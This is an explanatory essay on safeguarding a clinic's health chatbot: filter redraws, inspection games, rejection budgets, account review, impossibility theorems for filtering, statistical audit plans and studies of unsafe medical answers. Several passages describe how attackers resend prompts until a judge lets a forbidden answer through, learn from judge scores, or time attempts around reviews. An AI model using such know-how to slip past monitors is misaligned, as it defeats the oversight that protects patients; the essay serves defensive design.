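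Drug regulators worry about repeated tests as well as repeated lots. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found firms that retested a sample until it passed and then disregarded the failures, a practice it calls "testing into compliance". The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) tells firms to set the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand and to report every result. A later pass does not cancel a failure unless the laboratory can identify an error that caused the failure. Before their regulator issued guidance in 2013, British laboratories mainly repeated a failed test twice and hoped for two passes, according to Graham's *Out of specification guidance* (2018). Graham, an inspector for that regulator, calls the logic flawed.

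A redraw differs from a retest because the system discards the rejected response and judges a new one, rather than judging the same one again. But both responses come from the same prompt, and in an attack the prompt is the source of the problem, like a bad lot in drug testing. Applied here, the FDA's rule would require the clinic to keep each rejection on record as evidence about the prompt, even when a later response passes.

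### Inspection games

Inspection games are mathematical models that do not assume people are honest. An inspector checks whether someone follows a rule, and that person may gain by breaking it. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field began with the analysis of arms control in the 1960s.

In the simplest inspection game, inspecting costs money and the inspector decides whether to inspect. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) states the standard result that inspection and violation both happen with positive probability. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies this to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. The inspectors should check just enough passengers that dodging the fare costs as much on average as paying it. With an invented fare of €3 and fine of €60, they would check 5% of passengers. If each check cost €1.20,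 2% of passengers would still travel without a ticket.

The clinic's judge checks every response, so a second game fits it better. Here the inspection always takes place but sometimes misses a violation. An attempt succeeds with probability b and fails with probability 1 − b, so it does not pay if b × gain is less than (1 − b) × penalty. Rearranging gives Avenhaus's condition for deterrence:

b < penalty/(gain + penalty)

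To deter a user who values the forbidden answer nine times as much as they dislike the penalty for a rejection, the judge must let through fewer than 10% of forbidden answers. If rejections carry no penalty, a judge that ever lets one through won't deter anyone.

Redraws weaken deterrence when the penalty applies only to requests that end in the fallback. With b = 10% and a single draw, a penalty of a ninth of the gain is enough to deter an attacker. With five draws, the attacker succeeds 41% of the time, and the penalty must be 69% of the gain. The clinic can avoid this by counting rejected draws instead of failed requests, but honest patients would then accumulate rejections they never saw.

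False alarms complicate the game because they also harm honest users. Avenhaus finds that some violations remain if the inspector may choose whether to inspect. The inspected party complies if the inspector always inspects and credibly announces the false alarm rate in advance. The best rate to announce is the lowest at which the inspected party no longer gains from a violation. For a filter, this suggests that the operator should publish and follow a rule that the system checks every response and that users lose access after repeated misuse. The rule will not deter someone who has nothing to lose or who wants the answer badly enough, so the clinic has to rely on a low miss rate against that person.

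### Fewer redraws and stricter thresholds

The clinic could stop redrawing for categories of request in which one leak might do grave harm. With b = 10%, this would cut the attacker's chance of success per request from 41% at N = 5 to 10%. Of the patients asking ordinary questions in those categories, 6.7% would get the fallback, up from almost none. If the categories made up 2% of requests, about 13 more patients in every 10,000 would get it. The attacker can still resend the request, so this defence only works with a limit on attempts.

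Another option is to raise the threshold after each rejection. Suppose the clinic sets it at 0.8 for the first response, 0.95 for the second and 0.99 for the third. An attack request then leaks 11% of the time, compared with 27% for three draws at 0.8. Across ordinary traffic, leaks fall from 0.46% to 0.31% of requests, but the share of patients left without an answer rises from 0.7% to 1.7%.

Most of the remaining risk comes from the first, lenient draw. Using a threshold of 0.95 for every draw would reduce the attacker's chance to 3.6% and leave 2.7% of patients without an answer, which looks like a better tradeoff. Escalation becomes more useful if the stricter threshold carries over to the same user's next request. Over ten single-draw requests, an attacker's chance of success would then be about 12% instead of 65%. But a patient whose first question triggered a false alarm would face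 a 25% false alarm rate on the second question and, if that also triggered one, a 50% rate on the third.

### Rejection budgets for each account

A rejection budget limits how many rejections one account can accumulate before it loses access. OpenAI has a similar system for businesses that build on its models. According to its guide *Safety checks*, OpenAI classifies requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. Businesses can attach an identifier to each of their users so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation.

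If an account closes at its tenth rejected draw, the chance that an attacker gets a leak first is at most 1 − (1 − b)¹⁰, however the system divides those draws among requests. This bound is 1% when b = 0.1% and 65% when b = 10%. A budget therefore helps a lot only if the judge is already good on the attacker's prompts. An attacker with 100 accounts gets back the original 1,000 draws, which is why OpenAI tells businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A clinic that ties each account to a patient record can prevent this more easily than an open website.

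The clinic can assess how the budget affects honest users by comparing how long they and attackers take to exhaust it. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) supports this measure by showing that an inspector can compare procedures using only the average run lengths under legal and illegal behaviour, provided inspections continue indefinitely and both sides discount the future. A patient who asks only ordinary questions reaches ten rejected draws after about 139 questions at a threshold of 0.8, but after only about 28 at 0.95. An attacker reaches ten after about ten draws at either threshold.

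Closing accounts on the basis of rejections alone would mostly punish patients who ask hard questions. Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker and the judge rejects 90% of the responses to it. In a million requests, about 59 attack requests would fail five draws in a row, and so would about 4,640 innocent requests from patients with hard questions. That is about 79 patients punished for every attacker.

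The clinic should therefore count only rejections in which the judge identifies likely misuse. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of an honest patient's draws as likely misuse, the patient would reach ten counted rejections after about 2,000 draws. OpenAI similarly limits its current blocks to users with suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

Even a narrow budget will sometimes penalise legitimate users. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block stays in place. It offers an access programme for beneficial work in the life sciences, but some researchers complain that they cannot get in. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a diabetes researcher describes delays on every turn of a conversation and occasional blocks on benign requests. These few complaints don't show how common the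 problem is. If a clinic's user exhausts the budget, a phone call from a pharmacist would be a better response than locking the account.

### Revealing little and reviewing across requests

Showing users the judge's score, or the sentence that triggered a rejection, helps attackers learn from each failure, as the word-highlighting tool helped Redwood's contractors. An attacker who sees only a refusal learns only that the attempt failed.

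Honest users don't get an explanation either, so a patient who gets the fallback cannot tell whether to rephrase her question or whether something she mentioned is an emergency. The clinic can help by writing a fallback that tells her what to do next without explaining the rejection. It can still follow Avenhaus's advice and announce its policy of suspending people for repeated misuse, because knowing the policy does not help anyone find the judge's weaknesses.

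OpenAI also uses a milder measure that reveals almost nothing. It may hold back the streamed response to a user it suspects while it runs more checks. If the response fails them, the user never sees even the beginning. An honest user has to wait longer. The clinic already holds back every response, so its patients would notice a further delay only if the extra checks were slow.

Reviewing requests together can reveal patterns that no single response contains. A person who reads an account's history can usually tell a worried patient asking about one drug from someone trying to extract a forbidden answer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes escalating a limited number of potentially serious cases to investigators, who assess them with additional context. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company combines automated detection with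 human reviewers, suspends accounts for misuse and may notify the police in egregious cases. Anthropic groups self-assessment flags nightly, also to find patterns across requests.

Reviewers' time is limited, so when they review matters. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calculates how an inspector should spread a few inspections over a longer period. Suppose the clinic's pharmacist can review the accounts on one day out of five, always catches misuse on that day, and imposes a penalty equal to what a successful attempt would gain. The best schedule gives each of the first four days a one-in-six chance of review and the last day a one-in-three chance. If the clinic commits to this random schedule, the attacker complies while a review may still come. After the review, nothing deters misuse until the next period, so the clinic should hide the review's timing from users.

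Review usually happens after the leak, so it limits further leaks but doesn't prevent the first harm. Staff also have to read conversations that patients may have thought were private. The clinic would have to tell patients this, and some might then hesitate to ask embarrassing but important questions.

### Theoretical limits on filtering

It may be impossible to build a filter that works against every attack. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that there are models for which no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their main theorem covers filters that run much faster than the model they protect. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which use cryptography to hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. The model can do that much computing, but the filter cannot. Similar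 limits apply to filters that can rewrite prompts as well as reject them, if certain methods of invisibly marking text are secure.

Their result on outputs bears more directly on rejection sampling. For any model, they construct a second model with a similar running time, along with a definition of harm. The second model's outputs are harmful under that definition, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

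If the judge can't distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones, it accepts both at the same rate, so b = 1 − a. With a false alarm rate of 5%, b is 95%, and acceptance no longer changes the odds that a response is safe. A stricter threshold would still reject both kinds equally. If every response were unsafe (p = 1), a single draw would leak 95% of the time and two draws 99.75% of the time.

These theorems show that such models can exist, but do not show how often ordinary models behave this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from users of the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had once seemed theoretical. The theorems also depend on cryptographic assumptions that most experts accept but nobody has proved.

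Ball and colleagues also concede that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned about outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. Much of the clinic's work is closer to the easy case, because a judge with an up-to-date reference can check whether a dose exceeds the maximum. Predicting how an unusual combination of five drugs will affect a frail patient is much harder, and an attacker could more easily hide a dangerous recommendation in such a case.

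A developer can also use a filter that the theorems don't cover. The theorems concern filters with no access to the model's internals, and Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires such access. Cunningham and colleagues built an activation probe that has some of this access, though they say that no defence is perfectly robust. A clinic that rents its model from another company may be unable to read activations, and would then depend on the supplier for this part of the defence.

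## Auditing delivered responses with sampling plans

Because no filter catches everything, the clinic should also have a pharmacist audit a random sample of the answers that its patients have received.

A factory buyer sends back a rejected lot before anyone uses it, but the clinic's patients have usually read their answers before the audit begins. Rejecting the lot protects those patients only if staff then review the rest of it and contact anyone who received dangerous advice. Rejection is mainly useful for stopping the same failure from continuing the next day.

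### Choosing the lot

Each lot should come from a single process. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the international standard for this kind of inspection, requires users to treat different producers or production processes separately. Changing the clinic's model, threshold or standing instructions creates a new process. If someone changes the instructions at noon, the morning's answers and the afternoon's belong in different lots.

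Suppose the clinic now uses a threshold of 0.95 and up to three draws. On the earlier figures, it delivers about 9,730 answers a day, of which six or seven are unsafe, for an outgoing unsafe rate of 0.066%. The answers delivered on a day with no changes make a reasonable lot for sampling.

The clinic can also treat a release as a lot and inspect it before patients see any of its answers. It runs last week's questions through the new version and audits a sample of the answers. If the sample fails, the clinic can hold back the release, as a factory holds back a rejected lot. However, replayed questions cannot show how patients would have followed up on the new version's answers, so the clinic still needs the daily audits.

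Some failures are visible only when the lot is a single group of patients. Suppose 2% of patients write in Portuguese, and 5% of the answers they receive are unsafe. Those unsafe answers add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. A sample of 1,340 answers from all patients would include about 27 Portuguese answers, of which one or two would be unsafe. Auditors who sampled only the Portuguese answers would usually find the fourth unsafe one within the first hundred.

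### Designing a plan

The clinic has to choose an acceptable unsafe rate, an unacceptable one, and the risk of a wrong decision it will tolerate at each. Suppose it considers 0.1% acceptable and wants about 95% of lots at that rate to pass. It considers 0.5%, or about 49 unsafe answers a day, unacceptable and wants at most 10% of lots at that rate to pass. For each acceptance number c, it finds the smallest sample size n that meets the 10% limit, then checks how many lots at the 0.1% rate the plan would reject.

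| Acceptance number c | Sample size n (approximate) | Lots rejected at 0.1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 460 | 37% |
| 1 | 780 | 18% |
| 2 | 1,065 | 9% |
| 3 | 1,340 | 5% |

The first plan to meet both requirements is n = 1,340 and c = 3. The binomial formula gives its OC curve, shown here beside the curve for the plan that allows no unsafe answers.

| True unsafe rate of the lot | Accepted with n = 1,340, c = 3 | Accepted with n = 460, c = 0 |
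|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 99.5% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 72% | 40% |
| 0.3% | 43% | 25% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% |

The larger plan gives the same protection as the zero-defect plan at 0.5% and more at 1%, although managers may think that tolerating three unsafe answers sounds careless. At the clinic's present rate of 0.066%, the zero-defect plan would reject about one day in four, compared with about one in 80 for the larger plan. Staff who kept investigating good days would soon stop taking rejections seriously. Even when the clinic accepts a lot, it should follow up on every unsafe answer in the sample.

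The larger plan can detect the kind of mistake the clinic is likely to make. If somebody accidentally reset the filter's threshold to 0.8, the outgoing unsafe rate would rise to about 0.46%, and the plan would reject 87% of days.

The sample size barely depends on the size of the lot. A week's traffic also needs about 1,340 reviews, so auditing weekly instead of daily would take a seventh of the work. The drawback is delay, because at a rate of 0.5% the clinic would deliver about 340 unsafe answers before the week ended.

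Double sampling saves work without a longer wait. The reviewer takes a first sample, accepts or rejects the lot if the result is clear, and otherwise takes a second. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example with two samples of 88 for defect rates of 1% and 5%. The clinic's two rates are a tenth of those, so it can use two samples of 880. It accepts the lot if the first sample contains at most one unsafe answer and rejects it if there are four or more. With two or three, it takes the second sample and accepts the lot if the two samples together contain at most four. This plan meets both of the clinic's requirements, and at the present unsafe rate it needs an average of about 980 reviews instead of 1,340.

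### When the auditor makes mistakes

At two minutes each, 1,340 reviews would take about 45 hours. The clinic could have a language model do the first reading, but it would have to be a different judge from the one in the filter, because the filter's judge has already accepted every answer in the lot.

Suppose the audit model has a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. In a good lot, where 0.1% of answers are unsafe, the apparent unsafe rate is 1.089%. In a sample of 1,340 answers, the model flags about 15, of which only about one is unsafe. Since the plan allows up to three flagged answers, it accepts this lot only about 3 times in 10,000.

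Quality engineers studied this problem in the 1970s. *Studies on Some Error Prone Attribute Sampling Inspection Plans* (Chakravartty, 2023) reviews their work and cites a 1973 paper by Collins, Case and Bennett for error rates of 25% or more among even the most experienced inspectors. Case, Bennett and Schmidt derived formulas for the average quality of outgoing goods under both kinds of error, covering nine ways of handling the defective items found. Hoag, Foote and Mount-Campbell added inspector error to the models for single and sequential sampling.

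Chakravartty works through a plan with n = 100 and c = 2, in which inspectors wrongly reject 0.5% of good items and miss 2% of bad ones. These errors raise the chance of rejecting a lot that is 1% defective from 8% to 18%, and slightly lower the chance of accepting one that is 10% defective, from 0.3% to 0.23%. Inspector error thus makes the plan stricter, even though the inspectors' miss rate is higher than their false rejection rate.

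As with the clinic's filter, false alarms outnumber misses when defects are rare, which here means when the defect rate is below a/(a + b). This threshold is 20% in Chakravartty's example and 9% for the clinic's audit model. A plan that ignores inspector error is therefore too strict below the threshold and too lenient above it. A reasonably safe assistant's defect rate will nearly always be below the threshold, so such a plan will be too strict.

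A plan that is not adjusted for inspection errors can also be expensive. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a dissertation from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, investigated the expected cost of using a plan designed for perfect inspectors when inspectors make mistakes. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* explores one remedy, adjusting the plan for the known error rates.

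The clinic's plan would then have to distinguish an apparent rate of 1.089% from one of 1.445%, the rate the audit model would report for a lot with 0.5% unsafe responses. These rates are so close that the plan needs roughly 8,500 responses, nearly the whole day's output, with c at about 108. Even a small error in the assumed false alarm rate would matter, since the plan would reject about half of the good lots if that rate were 1.2% instead of 1%.

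A better remedy is to have a pharmacist check the flagged answers and count only those she confirms. If she makes no mistakes, this removes the false alarms and leaves only the audit model's misses. The misses make the plan too lenient, because it now counts only 90% of the unsafe answers and would accept 15% of lots in which 0.5% of answers are unsafe. Dividing the sample size by 0.9, which gives n = 1,490 with c = 3, returns both risks to their intended values. The pharmacist then reads about 16 flagged answers from a good lot, which takes half an hour.

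The correction works only if the clinic knows how often the audit model misses unsafe answers that have already passed the filter. That miss rate may be well above 10%. If it were 50%, the corrected plan would accept about half of the lots in which 0.5% of answers are unsafe. The pharmacist should therefore also read a random sample of the unflagged answers.

### Switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection

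A plan for a single lot does not use the results of earlier lots. ISO 2859-1 adds switching rules that make inspection stricter after failures and lighter after a good record. The current edition, the third, dates from January 2026 and replaced the 1999 edition. Its main addition is a procedure for skipping some lots. It also replaces the printed OC curves for individual plans with an explanation of how to calculate them. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, reported that ISO's editors had introduced errors, so users should check for corrections.

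The triggers below come from SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, and the right-hand column suggests how the clinic could apply them.

| Trigger in the standard | Change in inspection | Possible equivalent at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail | Normal to tightened | Keep n at 1,340 but lower c to 2, and look for the cause |
| Five consecutive lots pass | Tightened to normal | Restore c to 3 |
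| Switching score reaches 30 | Normal to reduced | Review a smaller sample |
| One lot fails | Reduced to normal | Restore the full sample |
| Five lots fail under tightened inspection | Inspection stops | Send every patient the fallback until the problem is fixed |

The switching score measures how comfortably lots have been passing. For a plan with c of 2 or more, the score rises by 3 points if a lot would also have passed a plan one step stricter, and resets to zero if not. Reduced inspection requires at least ten such passes in a row. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, it cuts the sample from 125 items to 50.

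Under the standard, stopping inspection means that the buyer accepts no more goods until the supplier has improved its process. This is the closest equivalent to taking an AI system out of service, but it comes too late for the clinic. If the unsafe rate jumped to 0.5%, at least seven lots would have to fail before inspection stopped, two under the normal plan and five under the tightened one. With daily lots, about 340 patients would have received unsafe answers by then.

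The clinic needs a faster trigger for a rollback (a return to the system's previous version). A single rejected lot in the first week after a release would be a sensible trigger, since the old version is still available and the new version is the likely cause. At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, the plan would wrongly reject about 5% of days, so the clinic would sometimes roll back a sound release, but this does little harm compared with a week of dangerous advice.

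If the clinic hasn't changed its system recently, a rollback may not help. The cause could be new official guidance on a drug, in which case the old version's answers would be just as outdated. The clinic would do better to send questions about that drug to a pharmacist until it has updated the model's instructions. It could also send them to a pharmacist after a single potentially fatal answer, no matter how many other answers in the sample were safe.

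Quick switching is a simpler scheme, which Romboski proposed in 1969. Inspection becomes tightened after any rejected lot and returns to normal after any accepted one. If P_N and P_T are the probabilities of accepting a lot under the normal and tightened plans, the scheme accepts this share of lots in the long run:

P_T/((1 − P_N) + P_T)

Suppose the clinic keeps n at 1,340 and uses c = 3 for normal inspection and c = 1 for tightened. At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, the scheme accepts 93% of lots, compared with 95% for the normal plan alone. At 0.5%, it accepts only 1%, compared with 10%. This improvement requires no extra reviews, but it applies only to a system that stays bad. The first bad day after a good one is still audited under the normal plan, so it has a 10% chance of passing.

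### Skipping lots

According to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990), Harold Dodge introduced skip-lot sampling in 1955 to reduce inspection when a long run of accepted lots suggests good quality. The inspector examines some lots and accepts the others without inspection. Under the 2026 standard, both the producer and the product must qualify, and the inspector randomly chooses which lots to inspect.

The clinic could qualify after, say, two months without a rejected lot or a change to the system, and then audit one randomly chosen day in four. This would need a quarter of the reviews, but a failure would go undetected for longer. If the unsafe rate jumped to 0.5%, daily audits would reject a lot after 1.1 days on average, by which time patients would have received about 54 unsafe answers. Auditing one day in four would take 4.4 days on average, and patients would have received about 216. The clinic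 should return to daily audits after any new release, because the record that justified fewer audits came from the old process.

### Dodge's continuous sampling

A live assistant produces a stream of answers, so dividing them into lots is somewhat artificial. Dodge's 1943 continuous sampling plan (CSP-1) doesn't require lots. As Hryniewicz (2011) describes it in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, the inspector examines every item until i in a row are good, then examines only a random fraction f. If the inspector finds a defective item, they go back to examining every item. According to SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1*, the same procedure applied to batches instead of items is called skip-lot sampling.

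Suppose a pharmacist reviews answers before delivery with i = 500 and f = 1/20, and replaces the unsafe ones she finds. If a share q of the answers reaching her is unsafe, she reviews this share of them in the long run:

f/(f + (1 − f)(1 − q)⁵⁰⁰)

At the clinic's present rate, she reviews 6.8% of answers. If 0.5% of answers were unsafe, she would review 39%, because she would keep finding unsafe answers and returning to full review. This feedback limits the average unsafe rate after her review to about 0.30%, whatever the value of q. An ordinary audit has no such limit because it takes place after delivery.

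The fraction f also affects how many patients a new failure reaches before the pharmacist finds it. If she reads one answer in 20, she misses an average of 19 unsafe answers for each one she finds. A higher unsafe rate means those 19 reach patients sooner, but doesn't change the average number missed. Choosing f therefore means deciding how many unsafe answers the clinic is prepared to deliver, on average, before it reacts.

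CSP-1 suits new releases. The clinic could give a new version to a small group of patients, review all of its first 500 answers, and move to sampling only after an unbroken run of safe ones. If the pharmacist kept returning to full review, the clinic would roll the version back. Later plans such as CSP-2 are less sensitive to isolated defects. Under CSP-2, full inspection resumes only if a second defective item appears soon after the first.

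An auditor's false alarms cause trouble here too. Case, Bennett and Schmidt analysed their effect on CSP-1 in 1973. At the clinic's present unsafe rate, an error-free reviewer would need to check about 590 answers on average to find 500 safe ones in a row. An audit model with a 1% false alarm rate would need about 19,000, or two days' traffic, unless a pharmacist checked its flags before the count restarted.

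The 0.30% limit assumes that unsafe answers arrive at random and at a steady rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a different one. Hryniewicz gives the formula:

(1 − f)/(1 + if)

For the clinic, this is 3.7%, about twelve times the ordinary limit. It assumes that an all-knowing "evil demon" sends only safe answers during full review and only unsafe ones during sampling. Hryniewicz reports that critics consider such conditions hardly realistic, which is fair for a factory. They are more realistic for a chatbot, because an attacker may be able to tell when a pharmacist is reading the answers if reviewed answers take longer to arrive. The clinic could hide the reviews by choosing answers for review at random and delaying some unreviewed answers by the same amount.

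### How much an accepted lot proves

The consumer's risk of 10% is the probability that a bad lot passes. But after an audit, the clinic wants to know how likely it is that the lot it just accepted is bad. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) calculate this second probability, called the specific consumer's risk, for plans from the 1999 edition of ISO 2859-1. They follow JCGM 106, an international measurement committee's 2012 guide to decisions based on uncertain measurements.

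Göb and colleagues considered lots of 1,200 items and counted a lot as bad if its defect rate exceeded the acceptance quality limit (AQL), the worst rate the buyer regards as tolerable. They found a high risk that a lot was bad if it had only just passed, with as many defects in the sample as the plan allowed. Under plans with small samples and a high AQL, this risk was close to 1.

For example, one of the standard's plans for an AQL of 10% takes a sample of 80 and accepts the lot if the sample has up to 14 defects. A sample with 14 defects has a defect rate of 17.5%, so the lot's true rate is very probably above 10%. The plan still accepts the lot because it is designed to avoid rejecting lots that are exactly at the limit, which sometimes produce unlucky samples.

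The clinic's plan has the same property. Suppose a sample of 1,340 contains three unsafe answers, and the clinic's prior treated every unsafe rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The probability that the true rate exceeds 0.1% is then about 95%, nearly the same as the plan's chance of accepting a lot whose true rate is exactly 0.1%. With this prior, if a plan is designed to pass 95% of lots at some limit, a lot that barely passes will always have about a 95% chance of being over that limit.

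This is less alarming than it sounds, because the probability depends on the threshold. The same lot has only about a 10% chance of exceeding 0.5%, the rate the clinic set out to catch, and its true rate is probably between 0.1% and 0.5%. If the sample contained no unsafe answers, the chance of exceeding 0.1% would be 26%, and the chance of exceeding 0.5% would be about 0.1%. The clinic should therefore record the number of unsafe answers found, because a pass with three is much weaker evidence than a pass with none.

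Göb and colleagues suggest adding the specific risk to the ISO standards alongside the traditional one. They regard the two as complementary, with the traditional risk useful for designing a plan and the specific risk for interpreting its result. They also suggest adding a way to include earlier evidence, which they express as a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for an unknown proportion. If the distribution before the audit is Beta(u, v) and the sample of n contains y defects, the distribution afterwards is Beta(u + y, v + n − y).

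Suppose the clinic's past audits justify a Beta(1, 999) prior, which has a mean of 0.1% and carries about as much weight as 1,000 earlier reviews. After three unsafe answers in 1,340, the probability that the rate exceeds 0.1% is then 79% instead of 95%, and the probability that it exceeds 0.5% is 0.3% instead of 10%. After a release, the clinic should give its past record much less weight, because the new version may behave nothing like the old one and a good record could make it look safer than it is.

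A plan can also target the specific risk from the start. *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive* (Bernburg and Klauenberg, 2025) does this for products that testing uses up, such as seeds, where only the untested remainder matters. Its plans keep the probability of a bad remainder below 10%. The paper compares them with a plan from ISO 2859-2, the companion standard for isolated lots, which tests 50 items and accepts the lot if none is defective. With a lot of 90 and a tolerable defect rate below 2%, the ISO plan's probability of a bad remainder is 44%.

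The clinic's reviews do not use up the answers, but the comparison is relevant to small groups of patients. If a group received 90 answers and the pharmacist reviewed 50 and found them all safe, there would be a 44% chance that the remaining 40 contained at least one unsafe answer. This figure assumes that every number of unsafe answers from 0 to 90 was equally likely before the review, which is very pessimistic. If the clinic had good reason to believe that one answer in 1,000 was unsafe, the chance would be about 4%.

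Limiting the specific risk takes many reviews when unsafe rates are low. To be 90% sure that a lot's rate is below 0.1%, starting with no prior opinion, the clinic would need 2,301 reviews without an unsafe answer. At the clinic's present unsafe rate, it would pass this test about one day in five. If it started from the Beta(1, 999) record instead, it would need about 1,300 reviews without an unsafe answer and would pass about two days in five.

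### Audits that can stop at any time

All these plans fix the sample size or the stopping rule in advance, but real audits often don't. A pharmacist might notice two bad answers about blood thinners, read more answers on the same subject, and stop when she feels she has seen enough. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid for this kind of audit, because an auditor who keeps checking the result and stops as soon as it looks significant will eventually reject even a sound system.

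*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that remains valid however the auditor chooses cases and whenever she stops. It treats the audit as a series of bets against the system. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, which grows when an answer is wrong and shrinks when it is right. The method sets the odds so that the stake's expected value does not grow if the system meets the required standard. In that case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality, which also underlies the token-by-token filter described earlier.

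Suppose the standard is 83% accuracy, and the auditor bets that some group of cases is only 63% accurate. Each wrong answer multiplies her stake by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76. If six of the first ten answers are wrong, the stake reaches 35, and she can stop and report a failure. If five are wrong, it reaches only 12, so she has to continue sampling or end the audit without a conclusion.

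The method tests whether any sizeable group of cases (at least 5% of all cases in the experiments) falls below the standard. The method cannot estimate the average error rate, because the auditor deliberately searches for failures. A second bet, running the other way, tests the auditor's claim that her search will find a failing group. If she loses that bet, the system passes the audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully pass a system before the auditor has used up a search budget chosen in advance, so an audit can end early only by failing the system.

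The method was tested on a language model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing or substance use, from clinical notes. People had already annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline matched their annotations 88% of the time, above the required 83%, so an audit of the average alone would have passed it even though its accuracy in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%.

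The automated auditor was not given the category of each case. It used the case's text and the results so far to predict where the pipeline would fail, and it increasingly chose cases from the least accurate categories. Its best version, which adjusted its bets as it learned and allowed for a slow start, detected the problem more often and with fewer annotations than any other method except an auditor given the weak categories in advance. In a separate simulation with science questions, an auditor given the location of the failure needed only 15–25 observations.

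A pass means much less if the auditor is weak. In the simulation, auditors that followed a fixed sampling scheme often passed systems with failures because they did not sample where the failures were. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows that the whole system is sound only as the budget grows without limit, and only if the auditor would eventually find any failing group.

The small samples also depend on how common the errors are. A category that is wrong 42% of the time takes few reviews to detect, but the clinic has to distinguish an unsafe-answer rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. The clinic can use the same kind of bet on a random sample of all its answers. Each unsafe answer multiplies the stake by 5, and each safe one multiplies it by 0.995/0.999, a loss of about 0.4%. The clinic would stop if it found two unsafe answers within the first 57, three within 459 or four within 861. At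 a true rate of 0.5%, it would need between about 740 and 1,140 reviews on average, fewer than the 1,340 in the fixed plan, and the pharmacist could check the total after every answer.

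## A complete design for a patient-facing health assistant

To design its filter, the clinic should first decide how many dangerous answers it can tolerate. It can then work out how good a judge it needs, and then choose the retry cap and the fallback. The unsafe rates in the clinic example were invented, but researchers have measured real ones.

### How often health chatbots give unsafe answers

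Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, asked four public chatbots 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. Physicians who did not know which chatbot had written each response rated 5.0% of Claude's responses and 13.5% of GPT-4o's as unsafe, with the other two in between. Several responses suggested giving water to infants, which can kill them. Only one physician rated each response, and nearly all the responses date from late 2024.

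Newer models may do better. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), physicians rated answers from four mid-2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They judged roughly 2–7% of the answers in two samples unsafe. The two studies are hard to compare because many of Afrasyab's questions deliberately left out information, and some answers came from a prompt that urged caution.

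Studies of single conditions show how serious the failures are. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT made a major safety error in 5.6% of 90 responses, Gemini in 10.0% and Doubao in 16.7%. In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, reviewers judged 16 of 150 answers about mouth ulcers potentially unsafe, but considered the problem minor in five of them.

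Many dangerous answers are dangerous because of what they leave out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Models gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9–24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Those cases are harder than most patients' questions, and the answers were graded against the standard of a complete consultation.

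### How well judges agree with clinicians

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it can see. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) took correct runs by AI agents in a simulated health-record system and made 416 copies, each with one error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test. Six open models judged the runs. When they saw the agent's actions and the patient's records, they missed 4–29% of the errors and rejected 1–14% of the correct runs. When they saw only the final answer, they rejected 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish them from the faulty ones.

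The clinic should therefore show its judge the patient's record and the current drug guidance along with the response. It can leave out the model's reasoning, which did not help Ghafouri's judges overall and made them worse at detecting misreported test results. A medically trained model is not necessarily a better judge. MedGemma, which is one, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the five general models caught all nine.

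*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 90 simulated conversations. The judges caught 77–85% of the failures that clinicians rated as having high potential for harm, so the miss rate b was about 15–23%. The clinicians disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time, which makes a very low miss rate hard to define or measure.

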